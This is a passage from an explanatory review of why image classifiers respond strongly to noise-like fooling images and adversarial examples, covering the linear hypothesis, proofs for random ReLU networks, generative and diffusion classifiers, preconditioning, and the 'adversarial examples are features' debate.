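Goodfellow and colleagues experimented with class outputs. Yosinski and colleagues extended the argument to units in general, writing that the abundance of unnatural images with extreme activations "can be explained by the locally linear behavior of neural nets". The extension needs no new mathematics, because a hidden unit has an input gradient just as the cost does, and activation maximisation follows that gradient. But Yosinski and colleagues were interpreting the earlier results and did not test the extension separately.

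Local linearity may also explain why the patterns fill the whole frame. A few pixels may be enough to show the object a unit detects, but the gradient for the remaining pixels is rarely exactly zero, so the search changes those too, and each adds a little to the activation. Yosinski and colleagues countered this with a regulariser that blanks out pixels with small contributions. They estimated each contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, which also relies on local linearity. They applied the estimate only to pixels that seemed not to matter, to avoid large steps beyond the region where the approximation works best.

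### Does the effect really grow with the number of pixels?

In the formula ε · m · n, doubling the number of pixels doubles the damage only if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that a unit with more inputs normally has smaller weights. Before training, programs set the weights at random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much from layer to layer. The damage then grows in proportion to n/√n = √n.

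With this correction, a unit in the worked example with 150,528 inputs and random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n has a mean absolute weight of about 0.002, a fifth of the value assumed earlier. A step of 1/255 now moves the output by 1.2 instead of 5.9. The output is typically about 0.5 for an image whose pixel values are around 0.5, so the invisible change is still more than large enough to reverse its sign.

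Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n rule holds for almost any layered ReLU network, convolutional or not. They assumed that the weights are random and independent, with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights. These conditions describe a network before training. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

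They then tested trained networks. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels across to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy hardly changed, but the total size of the gradient grew in proportion to √n and the networks became easier to fool. Copying pixels adds no information and makes the task no harder, so the vulnerability seems to come from the network rather than the photographs. The effect weakened with robust training and disappeared when that training was strong enough. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce the √n growth, but high resolution doesn't make it inevitable.

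Researchers still disagree about which aspect of high dimension matters. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples became easier to make as the input dimension rose, across many datasets and network designs. They left open whether the cause lies in the networks or in the way data spread out in high-dimensional space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits the linear theory as the first to blame excessive linearity in high dimensions, but emphasises the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a concept rather than the number of pixels.

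### Proofs for random networks

ReLU networks are not smooth, because a small step in the input can switch some ReLUs on or off, and each switch changes the gradient. The linear argument works in a network with hidden layers only if the combined effect of these switches is small over the distance needed to change the network's answer.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that a network with one hidden layer and random weights is close to linear over a much longer distance than an attack needs. The network has a single output, whose sign is its answer. They scaled the input to an L2 size of √n, where n is the number of input values. For an ImageNet picture, √n is 388. At a typical input, the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, so a step of length around 1 along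 the gradient is enough to reverse the sign. The gradient barely changes until the length of the step becomes comparable with 388.

The proof also limits how many ReLUs can switch. For a step of length 1 in any direction chosen in advance, the chance that a given ReLU switches is at most about √(2 log n / n), which is 1.3% when n is 150,528. In high dimensions, a short step is nearly at right angles to most of the weight vectors, so it changes most of the weighted sums too little to move them past zero. Bubeck and colleagues note that, for ReLU networks, a single direction that depends only on the weights could replace the gradient at each input. This agrees with the earlier claim that the direction of a change matters more than its starting point. They describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

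These results hold with high probability for weights drawn from a normal distribution. For ReLU, the hidden layer must have somewhat more units than the input has dimensions, but not exponentially many. Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on random networks with up to six hidden layers. When the networks were large enough, one gradient step changed the output's sign for every input they tried.

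Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The change needed is again about 1/√n of the input's size, although the constants in the theorem grow quickly with depth. They also found that if the number of layers is at least the cube of the number of inputs, a random network can compute almost the same output for every input of a given size, and then it has no adversarial examples. For a CIFAR-10 picture that would mean about 29 billion layers, so this exception limits the theorem but is not a practical way to build a safer network.

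Later proofs cover more kinds of random network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) deals with two-layer networks whose units use functions other than ReLU. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deals with convolutional networks, although the result for ReLU is still a conjecture.

But a random network recognises nothing, and training could make it more or less linear. Bartlett and colleagues call this an open question. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a partial answer for networks trained by gradient descent on artificial data with a known structure. It proves that a small change, made by adding the patterns of one class and subtracting those of the other, fools the trained network on almost every input. For networks trained on photographs, the evidence comes from measurements, and some of it counts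 against the linear view.

### Far from the data

The random-network theorems concern small changes, but fooling images are far from any photograph and so need a different result. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) supplied one in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* by asking what happens when every pixel value is multiplied by an increasingly large number α.

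A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of linear regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. As α grows, the image therefore eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. For example, if there are only two classes, and their logits grow at rates of 0.3 and 0.2 with no constant terms, the gap is 5 when α is 50 and 10 when α is 100. The confidence is then 99.3% at the first point and 99.995% at the second.

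The theorem applies to almost every starting image and to both trained and random networks. It assumes that no two classes have exactly the same weights in the last region, which is nearly always true. Hein and colleagues also proved that an RBF network, by contrast, gives every class almost the same probability when the input is far from its templates. This matches the 0% error rate on noise.

The theorem's more serious assumption is that pixel values can grow without limit. Real pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a valid image may never reach the last region, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They measured how far random noise had to be scaled up before ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number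 photographs. When they cut the scaled values back to the valid range, the networks were still over 95% confident on more than 98% of the images. But at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at their maximum, so these images are no longer pushed far along a line, and the theorem does not account for the networks' high confidence in them.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks of the same design to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the most misleading variations they could find near each one. Test errors changed by less than half a percentage point. After the same scaling and cutting back to the valid pixel range, the share of overconfident images fell to 0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for SVHN. The MNIST network still reached 99.9% confidence when pixel values could grow without limit, as the theorem implies, but the median scaling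 factor was 3 × 10¹⁵. A piecewise-linear network therefore does not have to be confident about noise within the valid range.

Pixel limits also affect the earlier noise test on MNIST. Only about a third of the values in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lie between 0 and 1, so most of the noise values could not occur in an image file. When Hein and colleagues gave an ordinary MNIST network smoothed noise with valid values, its average confidence was 46%. The comparison with the earlier 92.8% is rough because the networks and the noise were different, but it suggests that distance from the data had a lot to do with the earlier result. A search that changed each value of the valid noise by at most 0.3 raised the average confidence to 100%.

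### Between the two

Linearity near a photograph and linearity far from the data are separate properties. The fast gradient sign method relies on linearity near a photograph, meaning that the gradient stays nearly constant over a small change. Far from the data, linearity means that a ReLU network eventually becomes a single linear function along any line outward from the origin. The slopes there need not resemble those near a photograph, so a network could have either kind of linearity without the other being useful to an attacker.

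Images made by activation maximisation usually fall between these cases. In the worked example, the adversarial change had an L2 size of 1.5, while the step from plain grey to the fooling image had an L2 size of 194, as large as the grey image. Bubeck and colleagues warn that even a random network may behave in very complicated ways over such distances. But the pixel limits keep the image from moving far enough for the theorem about distant inputs to apply.

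In activation maximisation, however, the linear approximation only has to hold for one step at a time, because the program computes a new gradient after every step. The activation can therefore keep rising even if the gradient changes many times. If it does, the finished image is a sum of many different gradients instead of a map of one set of signs, and ε · m · n no longer predicts how strongly the unit will respond.

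## The view that nothing in the search keeps the image natural

Activation maximisation optimises only for a higher activation, which an image can produce without looking like anything. Nguyen and colleagues built their main hypothesis about fooling images on this point. A classifier learns to tell classes apart, but not which images are likely to occur. A related claim is that the search tends to produce fine static because the gradient gives fine detail too much weight.

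### What a classifier leaves out

A softmax classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the image x. Researchers call a model that learns only this a discriminative model. A generative model also learns how probable the image itself is, written p(x), or how probable it is among pictures of one class, written p(x|y). Bayes' theorem connects the three:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

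In a simple example, a classifier tells cats from dogs by one measurement, x. Cats average −1 and dogs average 1, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. The true probability that an animal measuring x is a dog, p(dog|x), is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This is 88% for an average dog and above 99.9999% for an animal measuring 10, although such an animal is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times rarer than one measuring 1. A search for the highest p(dog|x) therefore keeps increasing x without limit, while a search for the highest p(x|dog) stops at the average dog.

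The classifier in this example is correct, because p(y|x) really is that high at x = 10. An image can therefore be classified as "dog" with near certainty even if it would never occur. In real networks, training also hardly constrains p(y|x) where there are no photographs, so the region assigned to a class can extend far into images that look like static.

This view overlaps with the linear one. The logarithm of the odds of "dog" in the example is 2x, a straight line, so a linear classifier would fit it exactly. Nguyen and colleagues treated the two explanations as compatible and cited work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy to support their own. But the linear view implies that the remedy is to make networks less linear, whereas Nguyen and colleagues proposed generative models, which could discount a confident label whenever p(x) was low. They couldn't test this in 2014 because no generative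 model yet worked well on images as large as ImageNet's.

The example also shows a limit of their proposal. A generative model that learned both bell curves perfectly and applied Bayes' theorem would still give "dog" a probability above 99.9999% at 10. Learning p(x) helps only if someone uses it to reject improbable images or to guide the search.

### Does the network store whole objects?

A stronger form of the argument, also common, is that a classifier doesn't need to learn that a jaguar has four legs, because the spots are enough to identify it. If that were true, no search could recover a whole jaguar from the network.

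Yosinski and colleagues doubted this. They pointed out that a search can look for an image that scores well on both p(y|x), which the classifier provides, and p(x), which comes from a separate model of natural images called a prior. Earlier researchers had used very simple priors, such as a penalty on large pixel values, and these may have been too weak. Using somewhat better priors, including slight blurring, Yosinski and colleagues obtained beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels long, in a frame 227 pixels wide. Blurring affects only neighbouring pixels, so the arrangement of distant parts must have come from the classifier. They concluded that the network stores the jaguar's legs as well as its spots, at least to some extent.

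They had chosen their settings by looking at the results of 300 combinations, and they displayed the most interpretable pictures. The beetle images therefore show that a classifier can store some global structure, but not how much classifiers typically store. This is consistent with the evolved images, in which extra copies of one part raised the network's confidence, because a network can store an object's layout even if a high score doesn't depend on it.

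### A generative model that was easy to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea that generative training would make a model confident only about real data. They used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that classifies MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.88%. Most generative models of the time either needed a separate discriminative classifier to reach good accuracy or made gradients hard to compute. The MP-DBM had neither problem, so the attack acted on the generative model itself. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the MP-DBM misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for the purely discriminative maxout network.

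Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough, though they allowed that some other form of generative training might help. Their conclusion is sound for adversarial examples, but their experiment did not test what Nguyen and colleagues had proposed, which was to distrust a label when p(x) is low. It counted wrong labels, and the MP-DBM might have given the altered digits a very low p(x) as well as the wrong labels. The experiment also started from real digits, so it provides little evidence about images optimised from noise.

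### Finding p(x) inside a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, found a way to train one network both to classify images and to model p(x), how probable an image x is. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same label probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Ordinary training therefore does not constrain the logits' overall level. Grathwohl and colleagues used that level to represent p(x), which they defined as proportional to the sum of e raised to each logit. Adding 10 to every logit in this example leaves the label probabilities unchanged but multiplies p(x) by about 22,000.

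The same freedom affects activation maximisation. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's input gradient. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. A search that maximises a logit may therefore follow patterns that training didn't correct because they had no effect on the loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues maximised the softmax probability, which the added function doesn't affect, and their images were still mostly unrecognisable.

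Grathwohl and colleagues called their network a joint energy-based model, or JEM. They trained it on labels as usual, but also to raise p(x) for photographs and lower it for images that the network generates. To generate an image, the program starts from a stored image, or from fresh noise 5% of the time, and takes 20 noisy gradient steps towards higher p(x). The procedure is close to running activation maximisation throughout training and lowering the score of the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, JEM was 92.9% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the same design with ordinary training.

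They then started from noise and searched for images that each network would classify as a car with more than 90% confidence. For the ordinary network, the search produced unstructured noise. For a robustly trained network, it produced images with some structure, though not realistic ones. JEM's images had visible parts of cars and some of the general look of photographs. This is the most direct evidence that a missing p(x) allows noise to score highly, because the search had the same goal each time and only the network differed.

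The evidence is limited because the pictures were small and the comparison covered a single class. JEM's training also resembles robust training, as Grathwohl and colleagues themselves pointed out, since both use the gradient to find images that excite the network and then reduce its response to them. The improvement may come from this repeated correction rather than from an accurate p(x).

Learned values of p(x) can be badly wrong. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, on pairs of images, one a CIFAR-10 photograph and the other a picture of a house number. It gave the photograph the higher p(x) only about 5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. JEM did so about 67% of the time. An ordinary classifier's confidence score separated the two datasets better than either model, at 93%. Rejecting images with a low p(x), as Nguyen and colleagues had suggested,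 would therefore have worked poorly with these models.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Much better generative models now exist. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. It can also be used to classify an image. A program adds noise to the image, uses the model to predict that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error across many noise levels. The error provides an estimate of p(x|y), which Bayes' theorem uses to calculate the probability of each label.

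Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked several generative classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tried using p(x) directly, by changing each pixel by up to 8/255 before classification to make the image more probable under the diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity change up to 8/255 | L2 change up to 0.5 |
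|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC (generative) | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| HybViT (generative and discriminative) | 95.90% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Discriminative classifier after the p(x) step | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion classifier after the p(x) step | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Robust training against L-infinity attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

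The two zeros confirm that being generative does not by itself make a modern network resistant, as the MP-DBM had shown for an older one. The diffusion classifier did much better without training on adversarial examples, but it still failed on most photographs under the L-infinity attack. The step towards higher p(x) made the largest difference, and it worked nearly as well in front of a discriminative classifier. Much of the benefit seems to come from moving the image back towards natural ones before anything classifies it.

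Chen and colleagues also proved how a perfect diffusion model would behave, and in their tests it classified every attacked photograph correctly. However, they defined "perfect" as having the lowest possible error on both the training and test photographs. Such a model labels an image by its distance from examples that include the unaltered original, so it can easily resist a small change. Its 100% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well a better diffusion model would do on photographs it had never seen.

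The results with the p(x) step also depend on the strength of the attack. Computing the exact gradient through five rounds of this step took too much memory, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation. With a single round they could run both attacks, and accuracy was 69.53% under the exact one and 69.92% under the approximate one. The small difference is reassuring, but defences of this kind have often proved weaker than first reported. When Chen and colleagues properly attacked DiffPure, an earlier method that uses a diffusion model to clean up images, its measured accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise reports that researchers had overestimated the gains from diffusion models. The leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, still rely on robust training, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion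 Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

### Shape, texture and blur

If generative training makes a network model the whole picture, the network should rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time. For three text-to-image models used as classifiers, the figures were 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. For ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, the figure was 21%.

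Part of this difference may have nothing to do with p(x). Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn from noisy images, and noise hides fine texture more than outlines. When Jaini and colleagues added similar noise to a ResNet-50's training and test images, the network chose the shape 78% of the time, although its accuracy on a wider set of distorted pictures fell from 56% to 43%. Noise can't explain Parti's result, because Parti generates pictures piece by piece without it. But *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wolff and colleagues (2026) partly reproduced the generative advantage by blurring the input to a discriminative model.

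Chang Ortega and colleagues isolated the effect of the training goal by training 11 joint energy-based models (JEMs) of the same design, ranging from purely discriminative to purely generative. They compared the networks with people on six kinds of test, including reliance on shape versus texture. The network that best matched people was always trained on a mixture of the two goals.

Generative classifiers also differ in which shortcuts they use. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that they perform better when test data differ from training data, and suggested that this is because they must model the entire input. However, *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers depended more on the background, and on the order of objects by size, than a version of CLIP did. The dependence on background is not very surprising, since a model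 of the whole picture includes it. A high score from a generative classifier therefore need not come from the object itself.

### Why fine detail dominates

The absence of p(x) explains why a search may end on an unnatural image, but not why that image is so often fine static. An unnatural image could just as well be made of smooth coloured blobs.

Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the second layer has larger weights on the first layer's fine-edge filters to make up for their weak activations. Those activations are probably weak because brightness in photographs varies much more over broad areas, such as between a bright sky and dark ground, than from one pixel to the next. The coarsest filters were about 17 times as active as the finest, so the finest would need weights about 17 times larger to have equal influence, and the gradient through them would also be about 17 times larger.

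A classifier with no hidden layers shows that this kind of compensation is reasonable. Suppose it receives two independent numbers that follow bell curves, one for coarse brightness with a standard deviation of 10 and one for fine detail with a standard deviation of 1. The two are equally useful, because the averages of the two classes differ by one standard deviation in each. The best linear classifier weights each number in proportion to the difference between the averages divided by the variance, which is 10/100, or 0.1, for coarse brightness and 1/1, or 1, for fine detail. The gradient is therefore ten times larger for fine detail, even though the fine number is no more informative.

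Yosinski and colleagues did not test whether trained vision networks follow this pattern. They assumed that a filter's average activation represents its whole range. They suggested that a similar effect might make rare features too prominent in higher layers, but the case for this is weaker than for first-layer edges because most channels in the higher layers had similar averages.

### Checkerboards

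Strided convolution can produce the checkerboards that *Feature Visualization* found in the gradient, because its filters can cover some pixels more often than others. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 contribute to only one. If all the weights are 1 and all the outputs matter equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so neighbouring pixels have gradients of 1, 2 or 4 in a regular grid.

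Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block, has a similar effect because it passes the whole gradient back to that activation. Several such layers in a row produce patterns at several scales.

A network can respond strongly to static even without overlapping filters. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so every pixel enters the first layer exactly once, and uneven overlap can't be the cause of any static. Yet in evolutionary searches by Gupta and colleagues, static fooled this network more easily than it fooled AlexNet or ResNet-50. Those searches used no gradients, so they don't show what a gradient-based image would look like on ViT-B/16.

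### Changing the step without changing the goal

Even a unit that gives equal weight to coarse and fine detail can lead the search to static. In the earlier example, coarse brightness has a natural spread of 10 and fine detail has a spread of 1. If a unit's activation is the sum of these two numbers, its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so a plain update with a step size of 1 moves both numbers by 1. That is a tenth of the natural spread for coarse brightness but a full spread for fine detail.

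An alternative is to measure each number in units of its own spread, which is called whitening when the numbers are uncorrelated, as they are here. The new coordinates are u₁ = x₁/10 and u₂ = x₂. Raising u₁ by 1 raises x₁ by 10, so the gradient and the step in the new coordinates are both (10, 1). Converting the step back to the original units multiplies its first entry by 10 again, which gives (100, 1).

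One whitened step from zero reaches (100, 1), where the activation is 101. The plain search needs about 50 steps to reach the same activation, at (50.5, 50.5), where the fine detail is about 50 times its natural spread and would look like strong static. The whitened result is also extreme, with coarse brightness at 10 times its natural spread, but its fine detail is within the normal range.

Every image has the same activation in either set of coordinates, so the objective has not changed. If neither number may exceed 200, both searches eventually end at (200, 200). They take different routes, so they produce different images if they stop early. On a real network with many separate peaks, the route can also determine which peak the search climbs.

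*Feature Visualization* applies this idea, known as preconditioning, to whole images. It describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, called the Fourier basis. If neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in the image, the strengths of the waves are uncorrelated, so the program can rescale each wave separately to give them all equal energy. The colour channels remain correlated, so the program removes that correlation with a further calculation based on the training photographs.

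The resulting images looked much better and developed faster, although *Feature Visualization* notes that a fair comparison is difficult because each version needs its own settings. It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. The activation kept rising as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests the search had not finished. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce fine patterns when all other regularisers were switched off.

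The choice of distance measure matters for adversarial examples too. The steepest direction is the one that raises the activation most for a given distance, so it depends on how distance is measured. *Feature Visualization* shows that, compared with the steepest direction under L2, the L-infinity direction contains more fine detail and the whitened direction contains less. The fast gradient sign method takes the L-infinity step, which changes every pixel by the same amount even where the gradient is tiny. Some of the graininess of its adversarial examples therefore comes from the attacker's choice of an L-infinity limit rather than from the network.

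### Existence and texture

Preconditioning can change which fooling image a search finds, but it can't remove any of them, because the network's weights stay the same. Fooling images can exist without excess weight on fine detail, since the evolved CPPN images fooled AlexNet with broad, regular shapes. A better explanation is that a classifier doesn't model p(x). JEM supports this, since changing the network's training turned the static into parts of cars.

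The emphasis on fine detail mainly explains the texture, but it isn't purely a result of the search. If a network multiplies fine edges by larger weights, strong static will excite it more than the faint detail in any photograph, whatever method finds the static. Pixels that contribute to two outputs instead of one also have more influence whatever the method. Of these causes, only the choice of step comes entirely from the search.

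A missing p(x) is a weaker explanation for adversarial examples than for fooling images. It explains how an image can be unnatural, but not why an invisible change to a photograph has such a large effect on the label. The linear view offers a reason for that effect. SBGC, whose labels come from an estimate of p(x|y), classified 95% of ordinary photographs correctly and none of the attacked ones, so its estimates must also have changed sharply over a very short distance.

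## The view that the patterns are useful features people cannot see

The linear view does not explain why the weights of a trained network look like noise. One possible answer is that noise-like patterns help to predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many such patterns. Classifiers learn them because training rewards only accuracy, and an adversarial example works by reversing them.

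### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. They consider two classes, with labels y of 1 and −1, and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

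Here E means the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label after the most damaging change δ that the attacker may make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its average falls below zero.

The earlier two-number classifier had one feature of each kind, coarse brightness and fine detail. Their standard deviations were 10 and 1, and the class averages were one standard deviation apart, so suppose the averages lie at ±5 and ±0.5. After scaling, both features have a usefulness of 0.45. If an attacker can change either number by up to 1, the usefulness of coarse brightness falls only to 0.36, but that of fine detail falls to −0.45, so fine detail now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't favour coarse brightness, because the two features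 predict the class equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this example, with two bell-curve classes in any number of dimensions. They proved that, for a given total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. The vulnerability arises because the limit on the attacker's changes is the same in every direction, but the best classifier measures each change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction.

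### Removing the non-robust features

If adversarial examples come from features in the data, then removing those features from the training images should make a network more robust, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They could not remove features directly, so they used a ResNet-50 already trained to be robust to changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5.

For each training photograph, such as one of a ship, the researchers picked another at random. They changed the random photograph over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced much the same response in the robust network's last hidden layer as the ship did, then labelled the result "ship". Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep its value from the random photograph, where it is unrelated to the label.

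They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. They also repeated the procedure starting from random noise and with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the real test photographs.

| Training | No attack | L2 change up to 0.25 | L2 change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Robust training on photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
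| Ordinary training on images matched to the robust network, started from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary training on images matched to an ordinary network, started from photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| The same, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. But robust training still did much better, which means either the changed images still contained some non-robust features or the data are not the only cause.

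### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment used non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then altered each training photograph so that this network would assign it a chosen wrong class. They limited the change to an L2 size of 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. They labelled each altered photograph with its wrong class, trained a new network on these pairs, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

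In one version they chose the target class at random. The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In the other version they moved every label to the next class, so cats were labelled "deer" and dogs were labelled "frog". The new network still scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect", the scores were 87.9% with random target classes and 64.4% with shifted labels.

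In the second version, the new network's answers on test photographs matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. A network that had learned from the visible content of the training images would have called a real cat a deer and got almost every test photograph wrong. The new network had evidently learned mainly from the tiny changes, and what it learned also held for unaltered photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the changes, the new network matched the correct labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted ones 65.5%, so it had learned from the visible content.

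If this view is right, adversarial examples should transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The designs that scored higher on real photographs were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

It is less clear why people miss these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human vision may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

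### What the view implies for optimised images

The argument made by Ilyas and colleagues extends to activation maximisation, although they did not study it. In their model a classifier adds up features, each multiplied by a weight, so the input gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients. A small change to the image can change a non-robust feature a lot, so the feature's gradient is large. Unless its weight is very small, it will dominate the direction of the search.

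In the example with two numbers, one step of size 1 along the best classifier's gradient, (0.1, 1), moves fine detail by its full normal spread but coarse brightness by only a hundredth of its own. The search therefore mostly changes the fine detail, which is the non-robust feature. The result looks wrong to people even though the classifier is responding to a feature that does predict the class.

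This holds only for moderate amounts of a feature. After 50 steps, fine detail is at 50 times its normal spread, and no photograph has a value that extreme from which to learn what it would mean. An optimised image can therefore consist of useful patterns and still be poor evidence for its class.

The images that started from noise in the first experiment come closest to testing this view directly. Those optimised to reproduce photographs' activations in an ordinary network did not resemble the photographs, but a network trained on them classified 45.6% of real test photographs correctly. Li, Wang and colleagues later repeated the procedure and describe such images as always noise-like. The 45.6% accuracy is good evidence that static optimised against a network can carry real information about classes. However, feature visualisation pushes one activation as high as possible instead of reproducing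 a real photograph's activations, so it may produce static with less information.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that visualisation methods which constrain explanations to look meaningful hide features that the network uses. They concluded that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the network is trained differently.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed. Two of the researchers who succeeded, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical at first. The debate was therefore about what the results meant.

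In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained eleven ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then attacked one of them. Each step of the attack changed the image to push that network towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the original class. This should cancel any pattern that networks in general associate with the target class and leave only the quirks of the attacked network.

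He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table compares his method with the usual attack, which follows the gradient of one network.

| Attack | Fooled the original network | Got the same wrong label from a new network | Accuracy after training on the images, correct labels | The same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
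| Usual, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on them learned only the visible content. Even when the images were made with the usual L-infinity attack, the network trained on them relied more on the visible content than on the hidden changes. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on how the attacker makes the images.

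Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features. Its images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image. Overfitting can evidently cause adversarial examples by itself.

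Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They had claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug would not remove the problem. They pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing useful from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on useful features. The reply is convincing, but it makes the claim weaker than the original paper's title suggests. It also means that a network's response to a piece of static is not enough to show that the static is informative.

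### Other explanations of the relabelling result

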